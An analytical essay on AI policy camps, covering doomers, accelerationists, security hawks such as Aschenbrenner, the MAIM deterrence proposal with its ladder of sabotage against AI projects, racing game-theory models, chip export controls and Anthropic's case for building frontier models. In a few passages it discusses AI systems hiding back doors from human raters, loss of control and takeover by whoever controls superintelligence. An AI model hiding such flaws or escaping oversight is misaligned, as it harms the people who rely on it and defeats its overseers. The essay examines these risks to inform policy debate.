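# AI policy actors who do not fit on a line from doomer to accelerationist

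## Doomers, accelerationists and the line drawn between them

Journalists, lobbyists and politicians often describe the argument over artificial intelligence as a contest between two camps. "Doomers" think advanced AI is likely enough to kill everyone, or permanently take control from humans, that its developers should slow down or stop. "Accelerationists" want companies to build and release AI as fast as they can, with few legal restraints. Many people and institutions with a say in AI policy belong to neither camp. Commentators usually place them on a line between the two, assuming that the more worried they are, the more restriction they favour. Accelerationists chose their own name, but "doomer" is often an insult.

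### Where the line came from

The camps took shape in public in 2023. On 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The pause was meant to halt the race towards more powerful models, rather than AI development in general. People now call these frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Much of the letter consists of fairly ordinary regulatory requests, such as audits, watermarks, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The fears it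 lists include propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of control over civilisation.

Ten weeks later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed it. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three companies that were building the most capable systems. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The statement did not commit signatories to any particular policy, and they could keep training larger models. So by the end of May 2023, some of the people who publicly professed the doomer's fear were plainly going to continue developing AI.

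The opposing camp had started a little earlier, as something close to an internet joke. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces it to May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, to a mixture of approval, criticism and puzzlement. The name is a pun on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry about extinction from AI. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a quantum computing engineer.

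Verdon, writing as Beff, set out the theory that summer in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It starts from a proposal by the physicist Jeremy England that matter tends to arrange itself so as to capture and dissipate energy. Verdon treats life, intelligence, companies and capitalism as larger and larger instances of that tendency. He bases his politics on evolutionary biology, citing a theorem of Ronald Fisher's, which he takes to mean that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. He concludes that a society that wants to adapt should keep many different experiments running. He thinks regulators steer a chaotic system using crude models of it, and suppress variety to make the steering easier. He offers little argument for why people should promote whatever the universe tends towards. He also accepts that intelligence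 will have to move to non-biological hardware to spread to the stars. Many supporters ignore all this. The investor Nick Davidov told Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, that e/acc just means curing the problems of progress with more progress.

Money and a famous name carried the idea beyond that subculture. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which lists Beff Jezos among its "patron saints". Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen and that Andreessen was about to appear at one of Schumer's expert forums on AI. The manifesto's list of enemies is more relevant here. It treats "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "sustainability" and "risk management"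 as names for a single campaign against technology. People who fear extinction and people who fear biased hiring software agree on little, but Andreessen sees both as obstacles. The idea of a single line from doomer to accelerationist comes partly from this accelerationist view of everyone else.

A month later, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Supporters of e/acc saw the dismissal as a doomer attack, and Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* presented it to general readers as an apparent clash between doomers and accelerationists. But a person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that concern about extinction had played little part, and that the directors mainly worried that Altman was gathering power and escaping oversight. This account comes from one anonymous source with an obvious interest in how the board looks.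 If it is even roughly right, the most famous episode in the conflict between the camps was largely a dispute about corporate control, and observers read it as ideological because they were already used to dividing people into doomers and accelerationists.

### What each camp argues, and what it wants

The doomer case starts from how engineers make these systems. They train a modern AI model on enormous quantities of data rather than writing it line by line. The model develops patterns of reasoning that nobody can fully read, so nobody can check what it is really aiming at. With a weak system this hardly matters, because people can notice bad behaviour and switch it off. They could not count on doing so with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Engineers ordinarily learn from failures, but a mistake in a superintelligence's aims could leave no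 one to learn from it. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, therefore says that time is running out. Some who share his view add, in The Public's Radio's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, that the methods behind ChatGPT have made it harder to align AI with human interests. If that is the situation, the people who want to build superintelligence should have to show that it is safe before they start, which they cannot do at present.

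Accelerationists start from people who are dying now. Andreessen argues that growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology. Since developed societies are losing population and natural resources are limited, he concludes that technology is the only lasting way to make people better off. Accelerationists see AI as the most general technology yet, a tool for solving problems of every sort, including car crashes and pandemics. Delaying it lets people die whom it would have saved, which Andreessen calls "a form of murder". Compared with those deaths, they see the extinction scenarios as fiction built on worst-case assumptions. They also argue that regulators would be bad at guarding against such scenarios, because the knowledge needed to run an economy is spread among the many people who buy and sell in it, and no central office can collect it. Compulsory safety tests and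 compliance departments cost a large company little but may bankrupt a start-up, so accelerationists suspect that big laboratories that ask for regulation want protection from competitors.

Both camps now have concrete demands. The main text on the doomer side is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, another project of the Future of Life Institute, whose website lists 134,015 signatures. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, among the supporters. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, signed as well, a pairing that the Future of Life Institute itself found hard to believe. The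 2023 letter demanded a six-month pause on all AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, while the new statement demands an open-ended ban that covers only superintelligence, which does not yet exist.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned a version of this into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with any of a list of "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It is much broader than the statement, and an obvious objection is that the ban on precursors could cover products already in use. Congress has not passed it. Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building more capable AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

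Accelerationists want either light regulation or none. Verdon seems to favor none, writing in his notes that the free market should be left to find the use of a new technology. According to Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026), the lobbyists have the more modest aim of a federal law with undemanding national standards that would override state laws, arguing that no company should have to satisfy fifty regulators. Accelerationists, including top investors in OpenAI, put $100 million into a political fund called Leading the Future to elect candidates who agree. Anthropic put $20 million into a rival fund.

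### The line in use

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months there, warning publicly that the company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put the warning's views at 142 million on X alone. Lichtenberg (2026) used the label "doomer" in the headline *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Within days the news agency AFP issued a guide to who was who, which the South African broadcaster eNCA ran as *Doomers and boosters* (2026).

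AFP sorts the field into two hostile camps and a cautious middle. It lists as doomers Hinton, Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a powerful enough AI would wipe out humanity. It also places Amodei in this camp, as the doomers' best representative inside the industry, but notes that critics call him a hypocrite for building the technology he warns about. The opposing camp includes Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, the start-up investor Garry Tan, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks the warnings are overblown. AFP puts OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in the middle.

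Amodei and Yudkowsky make an odd pair, because Yudkowsky believes that Anthropic will probably get everyone killed, as Vox reported in March. Vox used the same line, with "two poles" and a "continuum" between them, but its placements were different. In its account, doomers think extinction is all but certain unless someone radically constrains AI, Anthropic wants careful guidance, and OpenAI and Google lean towards the accelerationists. Two competent accounts, six months apart, therefore disagree about where three of the most important companies stand. Some of the disagreement is a matter of judgement, but most of it probably comes from the word "doomer", which AFP applies to people who issue warnings and Vox reserves for people with an extreme belief.

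*The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier, 2026), an essay by a law scholar at the University of Texas, gives a third definition, in which a doomer is someone who demands extensive testing of AI models before their general release. This is a fairly mild policy, which a person might favour only because they worry about attacks on hospital computers. Writing in May 2026, Frazier argued that the division between doomers and accelerationists was over. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had found that unskilled attackers could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI to carry out extensive cyberattacks, and both companies had withheld the models from the public. The Trump administration, until then the accelerationists' best example of a government on their side, was reportedly considering a review of models before release, and its chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, had compared the idea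 to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Frazier concluded that accelerationist or doomer "was always a false choice", because one can want AI to spread fast and still oppose releasing the best hacking tools while water systems and banks have no defence.

The essay's argument is sound, but its forecast was wrong. Four months later, AFP's writers found that the debate had "hardened into warring camps". Earlier objections had fared no better. In September 2023, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, by the security researcher Bruce Schneier, had divided the debate into three groups: doomsayers, reformers, who care about the harm AI does today, and warriors, who talk about China and national security. Writers who notice that two camps are too few more often add a middle. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* does this for American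 conservatives, placing a large, persuadable group that includes most elected Republicans between two poles. Adding a middle gives a more accurate picture of how many people are extreme, but it still treats people as differing in only one respect.

### What a place on the line is supposed to settle

People who use the line from doomer to accelerationist assume that a person's place on it shows both how dangerous they think AI is and how they would answer every question of AI policy. The belief about danger is often expressed as P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will lead to human extinction or a comparable disaster. Catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers death or loss of power on a vast scale, whether through loss of control, misuse or war. Policy views are harder to define, but six questions cover most of what legislators and diplomats are fighting about.

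1. Should the law require developers to test frontier models before release?
2. Should binding rules cover the harms AI does at present, such as discrimination in hiring or intrusive surveillance? AI ethics critics, who put these harms first and doubt predictions of an AI takeover, want such rules.
3. Should governments impose export controls on China, limiting its purchases of advanced AI chips or its access to them?
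4. Should the law limit open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them?
5. Should rival companies and states agree to slow down together? They could do it by a pause, which halts frontier training, or by pacing, which limits its speed so that safety work can keep up.
6. Should governments ban superintelligence until someone has shown it to be safe?

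A pure doomer on the line answers yes to all six questions, and a pure accelerationist answers no to all six. Each question has a cut-off somewhere between them, where everyone on the doomer side says yes and everyone else says no. The cut-off for testing would be near the accelerationist end, since even mildly worried people favour it, and the one for a ban on superintelligence would be near the doomer end. So anyone who supports a drastic measure also supports all the milder ones. Six yes-or-no questions have 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of answers, but the line allows only seven of them. Headlines that use the word "doomer" don't imply anything this exact, and a loose tendency in this direction would be good enough for many purposes. But the exact version shows how much the line rules out, and so what would count as a misplacement, meaning a case in which someone's place on the line gives a wrong,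 contradictory or unstable account of what they believe or support.

An actor can fail to fit the line in four ways. The simplest is that their belief about AI risk doesn't lead to the policy the line predicts. On the line, fear of AI leads to restraint, as it does for Yudkowsky. But people may also fear who gets AI first, and that fear may lead them to support racing, which means developing AI as fast as needed to stay ahead of a rival. A senator might put P(doom) at 20 per cent and still vote to fund the largest training cluster in the country, because she is sure that a hostile state will otherwise build one. Her belief belongs near the doomer end of the line and her vote near the accelerationist end. A security hawk, who judges AI policy first by whether their own state keeps its lead, can reason this way without confusion.

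People's answers also may not follow a single order. One person with an unusual set of answers might only show that a cut-off is in the wrong place, so it takes two people to make the problem clear. Suppose a trade union lawyer wants strict rules on hiring software and thinks a ban on superintelligence would ban something imaginary, while an engineer wants the ban and thinks the hiring rules are a waste of time. Whichever measure is treated as more drastic, one of the two people supports it but rejects the milder one, so no ordering of the questions puts both of them on the same line.

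The line from doomer to accelerationist also misplaces people who want some AI technologies to move faster and others slower, which is a consistent position because the technologies do different things. A hypothetical virologist might want governments to rush out software that designs vaccines and to hold back models that could help an amateur design a virus. Averaging her two answers would put her in the cautious middle with the big corporations, where she doesn't belong. Some people advocate this selective approach under the name defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people ahead of those that help attackers or concentrate power.

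Finally, where an actor seems to fall on the line can depend on the setting. Governments address different audiences in domestic speeches, summits with a rival, multilateral declarations and party journals. A hypothetical technology minister could sign a declaration on catastrophic risk abroad and, the same week, promise founders at home that there will be no new rules. One of the two statements may be insincere, or the minister may want other countries bound and his own left free, which is a coherent position. Observers who heard only one of the statements would place him at different points on the line depending on which one they heard.

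## Security hawks who accept the danger and still want to race

Leopold Aschenbrenner spent a year at OpenAI researching how to keep very capable AI under control. In June 2024, after leaving the company, he published Situational Awareness, a long series of essays that is probably the fullest case for racing by anyone who thinks AI could go catastrophically wrong. The essays reportedly influenced people in American policy circles.

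The chapter *IIIc. Superalignment* of *Situational Awareness* explains what worries Aschenbrenner. Developers make today's models behave partly by asking people to rate their answers and training the models to produce more of what the raters liked. This only works if the raters understand what they are rating. If an AI system wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, a human rater couldn't tell whether the code contained a hidden back door, and so couldn't penalise it. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers can solve this problem, and he writes "I am not a doomer". But he also thinks AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in less than a year, which would leave very little time to find and fix failures, a prospect he admits sounds terrifying.

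Leopold Aschenbrenner criticizes both doomers and accelerationists in "Parting Thoughts", the last chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He credits the doomers with foresight but calls their proposals naive, because an indefinite pause ignores the threat from authoritarian states. He thinks supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc) can deny the risks only by denying that AI will become very powerful, which makes them "real stagnationists". He calls his own position AGI realism, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches capable people at every kind of mental work.

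### The argument for racing

People who argue for racing believe that superintelligence is close. Aschenbrenner expects it before the end of the decade, because he thinks AI systems will soon be able to do AI research themselves. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) illustrate this with a company that runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if bottlenecks kept the overall gain to a factor of ten, a decade of progress would take a year. Many of the hawks' fiercest opponents also think superintelligence is close. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, say they expect superhuman AI soon.

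Aschenbrenner argues that whoever gets superintelligence first will be able to defeat everyone else. Situational Awareness' chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the Gulf War of 1991 as a guide. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology twenty or thirty years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because superintelligent engineers might get through decades of military research in a few years. He also expects the leader to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them. It would find submarines with better sensors and reach the missiles with swarms of tiny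 drones.

Aschenbrenner thinks it would be a catastrophe if a dictatorship built superintelligence first. Past dictators had to worry about coups and uprisings, but one with a robot army and police force would not, and might stay in power permanently. His preference for democracies is a humble one. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and he wants to keep institutions that let people notice their mistakes and try something else. He also admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend.

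He does not expect China to hold back, though. In 2024 he thought its laboratories were well behind but could catch up if the country's leaders decided AGI mattered. China had added about as much electricity capacity in the previous decade as the United States has in total, and he thought Chinese spies could easily steal American research. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely scrap many nuclear weapons because both kept thousands more, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in superintelligence were decisive, a country that cheated could win everything.

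If all this is right, the United States has to race now to build a lead wide enough that it can be careful later. With a two-year lead, it could delay for six months at a critical point or move much of its computing power into safety research, whereas a two-month lead would leave no room to slow down. Once China could see that it had lost, the United States would offer to leave it alone and share the benefits of superintelligence in return for rules against the technology's spread. The plan relies on American leaders choosing to give up part of their lead when it is most valuable, and Aschenbrenner offers little reason to think they would.

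Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this set of beliefs the dominance doctrine. They contrast it with an extinction doctrine, whose supporters largely agree about how powerful superintelligence would be and how soon it might arrive, but expect its makers to lose control of it. But they also say that many people who mainly hold the dominance doctrine see a significant probability of catastrophe. They say Aschenbrenner fits one doctrine relatively well, yet quote him as an example of this hedging. Two of them work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, so they might want to find fear among their opponents, but the words they quote are clear.

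Since 2024 Aschenbrenner has mostly expressed his views through investments. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into ...* (Goldman, 2025) describes the $1.5 billion hedge fund he built on the essays' forecasts. By March 2026 the fund was betting on power companies and Bitcoin miners (Goldman, 2026, *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*). In July it nearly collapsed (Roytburg, 2026, *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*). Aschenbrenner now has a large financial interest in the expansion he called for, though this doesn't show whether his argument is correct.

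### How bad would a rival's victory be?

A calculation shows how someone can fear AI and still want to race. Suppose human extinction counts as a loss of 1, domination by a rival state as some fraction of that, *d*, and victory for one's own side as no loss. If a country slows down, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone loses control of AI and everyone dies. If that doesn't happen, there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival wins. Racing raises the first chance to 20 per cent and lowers the second to 10 per cent.

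The expected loss is the chance of losing control, plus the chance of keeping it multiplied by the rival's chance of winning and by *d*:

- Slowing: 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.5 × *d*) = 0.1 + 0.45*d*
- Racing: 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.1 × *d*) = 0.2 + 0.08*d*

| Cost of rival domination (*d*) | Expected loss from slowing | Expected loss from racing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.190 | 0.216 | Slow down |
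| 0.6 | 0.370 | 0.248 | Race |
| 1.0 | 0.550 | 0.280 | Race |

The two policies are equally good when *d* is about 0.27. Someone who thinks rival domination would be a fifth as bad as extinction should slow down, while someone who thinks it would be three-fifths as bad should race, even if they agree on every probability in the example. The person who races knowingly accepts twice the chance of extinction, so we can't infer how people will vote from how much they fear AI.

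People have disagreed about *d* since the start of the nuclear age. The physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind, which puts *d* close to zero (Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies a *d* of 1 or more. If *d* were 1 and the other figures stayed the same, racing would be worthwhile as long as the chance of losing control was below 50 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials will reason this way and accept a double-digit risk of losing control for fear of falling behind.

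The result also depends heavily on what China does. The 50 per cent figure makes sense if China keeps racing while the United States slows down. If American restraint led China to slow down too, China's chance of winning might be much lower. If that chance were below about 27 per cent, slowing down would be better even for someone who sets *d* at 0.6. Many objections to racing are objections to the 50 per cent figure.

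### Deterring any bid for sole control

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that such a project would be a disaster, because satellites could easily spot it and China would act before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They care about American power as much as the commission does, but they want states to deter one another from attempting such projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

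Suppose the United States starts a project that would give it sole control of superintelligence. If the Americans lose control of the system, China is in danger along with everyone else. If they keep control, China is at their mercy. Chinese leaders therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished, and Hendrycks and colleagues set out how they could do it, in order of escalation:

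1. Spies read the developer's internal messages and break into its employees' phones.
2. Hackers or insiders steal the model's trained parameters or quietly spoil its training. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the developer may not realise that anyone has interfered.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres, or the power stations that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike the data centres or power stations.
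5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The United States would struggle to protect a superintelligence project. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as usual and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it. American leaders who understood this would expect to lose the project, so they wouldn't start it. Chinese leaders would reach the same conclusion about a project of their own. Both countries would put off superintelligence without negotiating a treaty.

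Deterrence only works if each side knows what the other will tolerate. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance which acts would provoke which responses, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections to prevent mistaken strikes on ordinary chatbot businesses. They point out that the Americans and Soviets agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, leaving both sides vulnerable so that neither would be tempted to strike first. They see the stand-off as a temporary period that would give states good reason to develop ways of checking on one another.

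*Superintelligence Strategy* is still a hawkish paper. It calls for AI-enabled weapons and American chip factories, and it dismisses a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities that would trigger one. But if its threats of sabotage worked, no country would build superintelligence for years, which is much of what the doomers are asking for. Aschenbrenner also fears losing control and distrusts treaties, but he wants the United States to try to build superintelligence, which the threats are meant to deter.

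Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that such a stand-off could last. Better chips and algorithms may eventually let developers do without huge data centres, which would leave no obvious target. If developers also became good at keeping hackers out, missiles would be the only threat left. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence might fire them at a nuclear-armed state. Barnett and Scher add that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in a rival state's spies and saboteurs. They nonetheless rate the risk of losing control as medium under mutual threats of sabotage and high under an American national project, and the risk of war as high under both. These ratings are judgements by people who favour an international halt, but they dislike both plans, so the comparison is still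 useful.

### Whether racing makes the danger worse

In the worked example, racing doubles the chance of losing control. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) shows how competition could increase that chance. In their model, teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and is the same quantity as *d* in the worked example.

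If two teams know each other's skill and the leader, ahead by Δ, takes care *s*, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own care to just below *s* − Δ. The follower can then expect to gain roughly *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it stays behind, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore take care up to Δ/*e*, or complete care if its lead is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, its level of care is 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, that chance rises to 70 per cent. If enmity stays at 0.5 but the lead grows to 0.5, the chance falls to zero.

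Hawks and their critics can both use this result. A large lead allows more caution, as Aschenbrenner says. But the more the teams fear each other's victory, the larger that lead has to be, and essays about the free world's survival are likely to increase that fear. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. This finding counts against the hope that transparency will calm a race, although their model includes no inspectors and no way to punish cheating.

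Katzke and Futerman argue that the hawks' own premises count against racing. If superintelligence would let one country overpower all the others, its rivals have good reason to attack the project early. If China could spy on the project, it could copy the work, and if it couldn't, it would have more reason to attack. A decisive advantage would also require progress too fast for rivals to match, which would leave less time to learn how to control the system. Finally, anyone who controlled a system that could defeat the Chinese army could probably defeat Congress and the courts as well, so a race to protect democracy might end with a coup in the winning country. Aschenbrenner hopes that the American constitution would prevent this, but it was not designed to restrain someone with a robot army.

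Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A state in a trust dilemma should race only if it expects its rival to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it does better by racing whatever its rival does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, so a state confident that its rival will hold back would get 8 points less by racing.

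Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by revising a prisoner's dilemma. They start with 3 points each for mutual restraint, 2 each for a race, 4 for a state that races alone and 0 for the one it leaves behind. They cut the payoff from a mutual race to 1 because of the added risk of catastrophe. They also cut the lone racer's payoff to 3, because a winner might not gain decisive power if its rivals were only slightly behind, or if they could steal its model or sabotage its data centres. Racing is then no better than restraint against a rival that holds back. They caution that only the order of the numbers matters, not their exact values, but the order depends on the size of that second cut. If a lone racer got 3.5 points, racing would still be the better choice whatever the other side did.

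A hawk can also accept that this is a trust dilemma and race anyway, because neither side gains by being the only one to stop. The case for racing then depends on whether states can verify each other's restraint. Katzke and Futerman think states could, since a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI. Aschenbrenner thinks states would be too tempted to run a secret crash programme. Hawks worry most about a rival that is certain to race whatever happens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider that case unrealistic and decline to say whether a country should race in it.

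Hawks also reply that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants. If so, slowing AI development would slow safety research as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if a race makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have each generation of models for only half as long before a more dangerous one replaces it. They also point out that technical research can't solve every problem. Better training methods would not persuade China to accept defeat peacefully, or stop a president from misusing an obedient system.

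### Whether there is a race at all

A more basic objection is that China may not be racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the contest between the United States and China for AI dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. He says that almost all the people promoting the stronger versions of the race story are in the West, and that many of them stand to gain from it through investment or lighter regulation. In his view, the companies racing to build AGI are mostly American and are racing each other. Amadori and colleagues quote him at length.

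Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that there was no race to AGI in 2025. Governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers were publishing open-weight models, which they would be unlikely to do if they saw them as decisive weapons. They fear that if the United States starts racing because it believes China is, China could start racing in response. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* presents a dangerous contest between states as a fact while helping to bring it about.

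Aschenbrenner has a partial defence, because he claimed only that China would start racing once its leaders saw what AI could do, and their behaviour in 2025 can't settle that. Amadori and colleagues mention some early signs, including a Chinese plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI and robotics, and reports that Beijing had warned leading AI specialists not to travel to the United States. Both would also make sense for a country that only wanted a strong technology industry. The objection should still trouble hawks. If China starts racing only because the United States does, then in the worked example its chance of winning against a slower America is well below 50 per cent, and the case for racing may fail even for someone who dreads a Chinese victory.

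### Who should get the chips

The dispute over export controls divides people differently, because those who want to win the race, deter it or end it all have reasons to restrict who gets the hardware. Aschenbrenner calls American controls on chips "incredibly prescient" because they help the United States stay ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small rogue states, but also to stop smuggling to China. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, inspectors would check the chips' locations, and the chips could shut down if they detected that someone had moved them to another country. Barnett and Scher are interested in chip controls as a way for governments to enforce a long halt.

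The most prominent opponent of export controls is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips. Huang has argued that the controls push Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei, and that the United States is better off if the whole world builds AI on American hardware. He has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but a hawk could also accept it as a way to stay ahead of China. Other opponents, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, fear that restricting chips would concentrate power and help bring about a world government.

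Situational Awareness itself partly supports Huang. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that Huawei's best AI chip offered a half to a third of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip, and he thought that was good enough for China. He expected electricity to limit the largest computing clusters more than chips would, and China is good at building power stations. Hendrycks and colleagues put more weight on chips, citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power that developers use for a model and its scores on standard tests. But a country that can make its own chips, even expensive ones, can get computing power without importing it.

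Companies can also get round the controls. A Chinese company that can't import Nvidia's best chips may be able to rent time on them in a data centre abroad, and a US rule of November 2026 targets this kind of remote access. Chips can also be smuggled. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a facility in Singapore might buy chips under a valid licence and then illegally send them to China. They want more officers to visit data centres and compare the chips there with the declared inventories.

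Safety advocates who support export controls risk making an agreement harder to reach, because Chinese leaders may reasonably see the controls as proof that the United States is trying to win. Slowing down a competitor is half of what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean by racing, and the other half is refusing to slow down oneself. The supporters also disagree about what to do with any time they gain. Aschenbrenner suggests that the United States might use a two-year lead to delay for six months at a critical moment. Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last for decades.

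## Laboratories that warn of catastrophe and build frontier models

Dario Amodei shares Aschenbrenner's fear that an authoritarian state will get powerful AI first. He also shares much of the doomers' fear that people will lose control of it, yet he runs Anthropic, a company that builds it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and some of its staff think their work could lead to human extinction. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. On the line from doomer to accelerationist, someone who believes that should want development to stop, but Hubinger was working at Anthropic when he wrote it.

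Critics often attribute warning of catastrophe while building frontier models to hypocrisy or marketing. Amodei's argument for doing both depends on whether the world is safer with a company like his at the frontier.

### Why a worried company builds AI

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls people asking whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, as though building it meant rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. His case for founding Anthropic has roughly four steps:

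1. Many companies and states can build powerful AI, so it will arrive even if one of them abstains.
2. How dangerous it is depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it.
3. A careful company with its own frontier model can study how such models go wrong, publish ways of making them safer, and help legislators work out what to require.
4. The world therefore runs less risk with the company than without it.

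The first step leaves out timing. If Anthropic had never existed, some of its researchers and investors would have gone to OpenAI or Google, but others would have done something else, so powerful AI might still have arrived, but later.

The third step depends on an assumption the hawks also make, that safety researchers need advanced models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses it to explain why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. He says slowing down to study those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. That is a good reason to have built them, but a weaker reason to build the next ones, since researchers have hardly begun to study those they have. Amodei partly accepts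 this, because he now wants an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

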